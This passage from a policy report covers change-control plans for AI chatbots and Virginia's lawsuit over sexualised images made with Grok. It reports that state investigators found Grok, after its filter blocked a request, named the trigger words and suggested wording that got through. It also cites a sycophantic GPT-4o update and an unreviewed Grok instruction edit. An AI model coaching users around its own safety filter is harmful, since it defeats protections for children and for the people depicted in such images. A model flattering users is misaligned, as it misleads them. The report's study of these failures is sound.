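Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without another review, as long as it follows the protocol. Any change outside the plan must go through the ordinary process. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them in the first assessment.

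A plan for Larkfield might permit edits to the chatbot's tone and reply length if the edited chatbot invents no fare rules when tested on 300 saved conversations. Edits about refunds would need separate approval. The company would commit to a pass mark before anyone wrote an edit or set a launch date. Such a plan would have helped with some of the documented failures more than others.

| Change | Would it fit a reasonable plan? | Likely effect |
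|---|---|---|
| Tessa's new generative answers | No, because the plan would allow only scripted replies | A new review before release |
| Grok's "white genocide" edit | No | A clear breach, though the author had already bypassed xAI's review |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Perhaps, if the plan allowed retraining on user ratings | Caught only if the protocol included a test for sycophancy |
| Claude Code's length limit | Yes | Caught only if the protocol included the broader evaluations |

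The approach suits medical devices because each has a defined purpose, and testers can often compare its results with a known diagnosis. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so its developer would have to write either a very long plan or one so loose that nearly any edit would fit. The FDA also employs specialists to review these plans, and no authority has comparable staff for ordinary chatbots. The approach is most promising for narrow products that can do serious harm, such as chatbots that give health advice, even if they don't legally count as medical devices.

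### Virginia's lawsuit over Grok

A company that breaks no AI law can still be sued if its chatbot doesn't behave as the company promised. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether a recent edit had caused the mistake.

On 23 November 2026 the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). According to A News, Virginia alleges that Grok's internal system instructions didn't adequately restrict sexually explicit content and were too permissive about potentially harmful requests involving minors. The report doesn't quote the instructions, so it is unclear whether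 the allegation concerns text that xAI had published.

Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, Musk personally pressed staff to loosen restrictions on Grok's image and video tool. If so, the instructions may have reflected the owner's decision, and a second reader would have had little power to stop them.

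Virginia argues under consumer protection law that the companies misled users by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It is seeking remedies including a court order, repayment to consumers and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. On this theory, the state has to show that the promises were deceptive, but not that xAI had a duty to test its instructions.

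No court has ruled on the allegations, and SpaceX, X and xAI had not publicly responded when Fox 5 DC published its report. In January, Musk had written that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated, "Literally zero". He attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" and wrote that the company fixes such bugs immediately. The complaint cites a study estimating that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 depicting children. Sexualised images are a broader category than naked images, so the estimate and Musk's statement could both be true.

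State investigators also tested Grok shortly before they sued. They report that when a filter blocked a request, Grok named the words that had triggered it and suggested wording that got through. If they are right, keeping the filter's rules secret gave little protection, because Grok disclosed them to anyone who asked.

The lawsuit came more than ten months after the images it describes, too late to catch a bad instruction before it did harm. But a court can order xAI to produce every version of Grok's instructions, the names of the people who changed them and their messages about why. These records could show whether staff raised objections and who overruled them.
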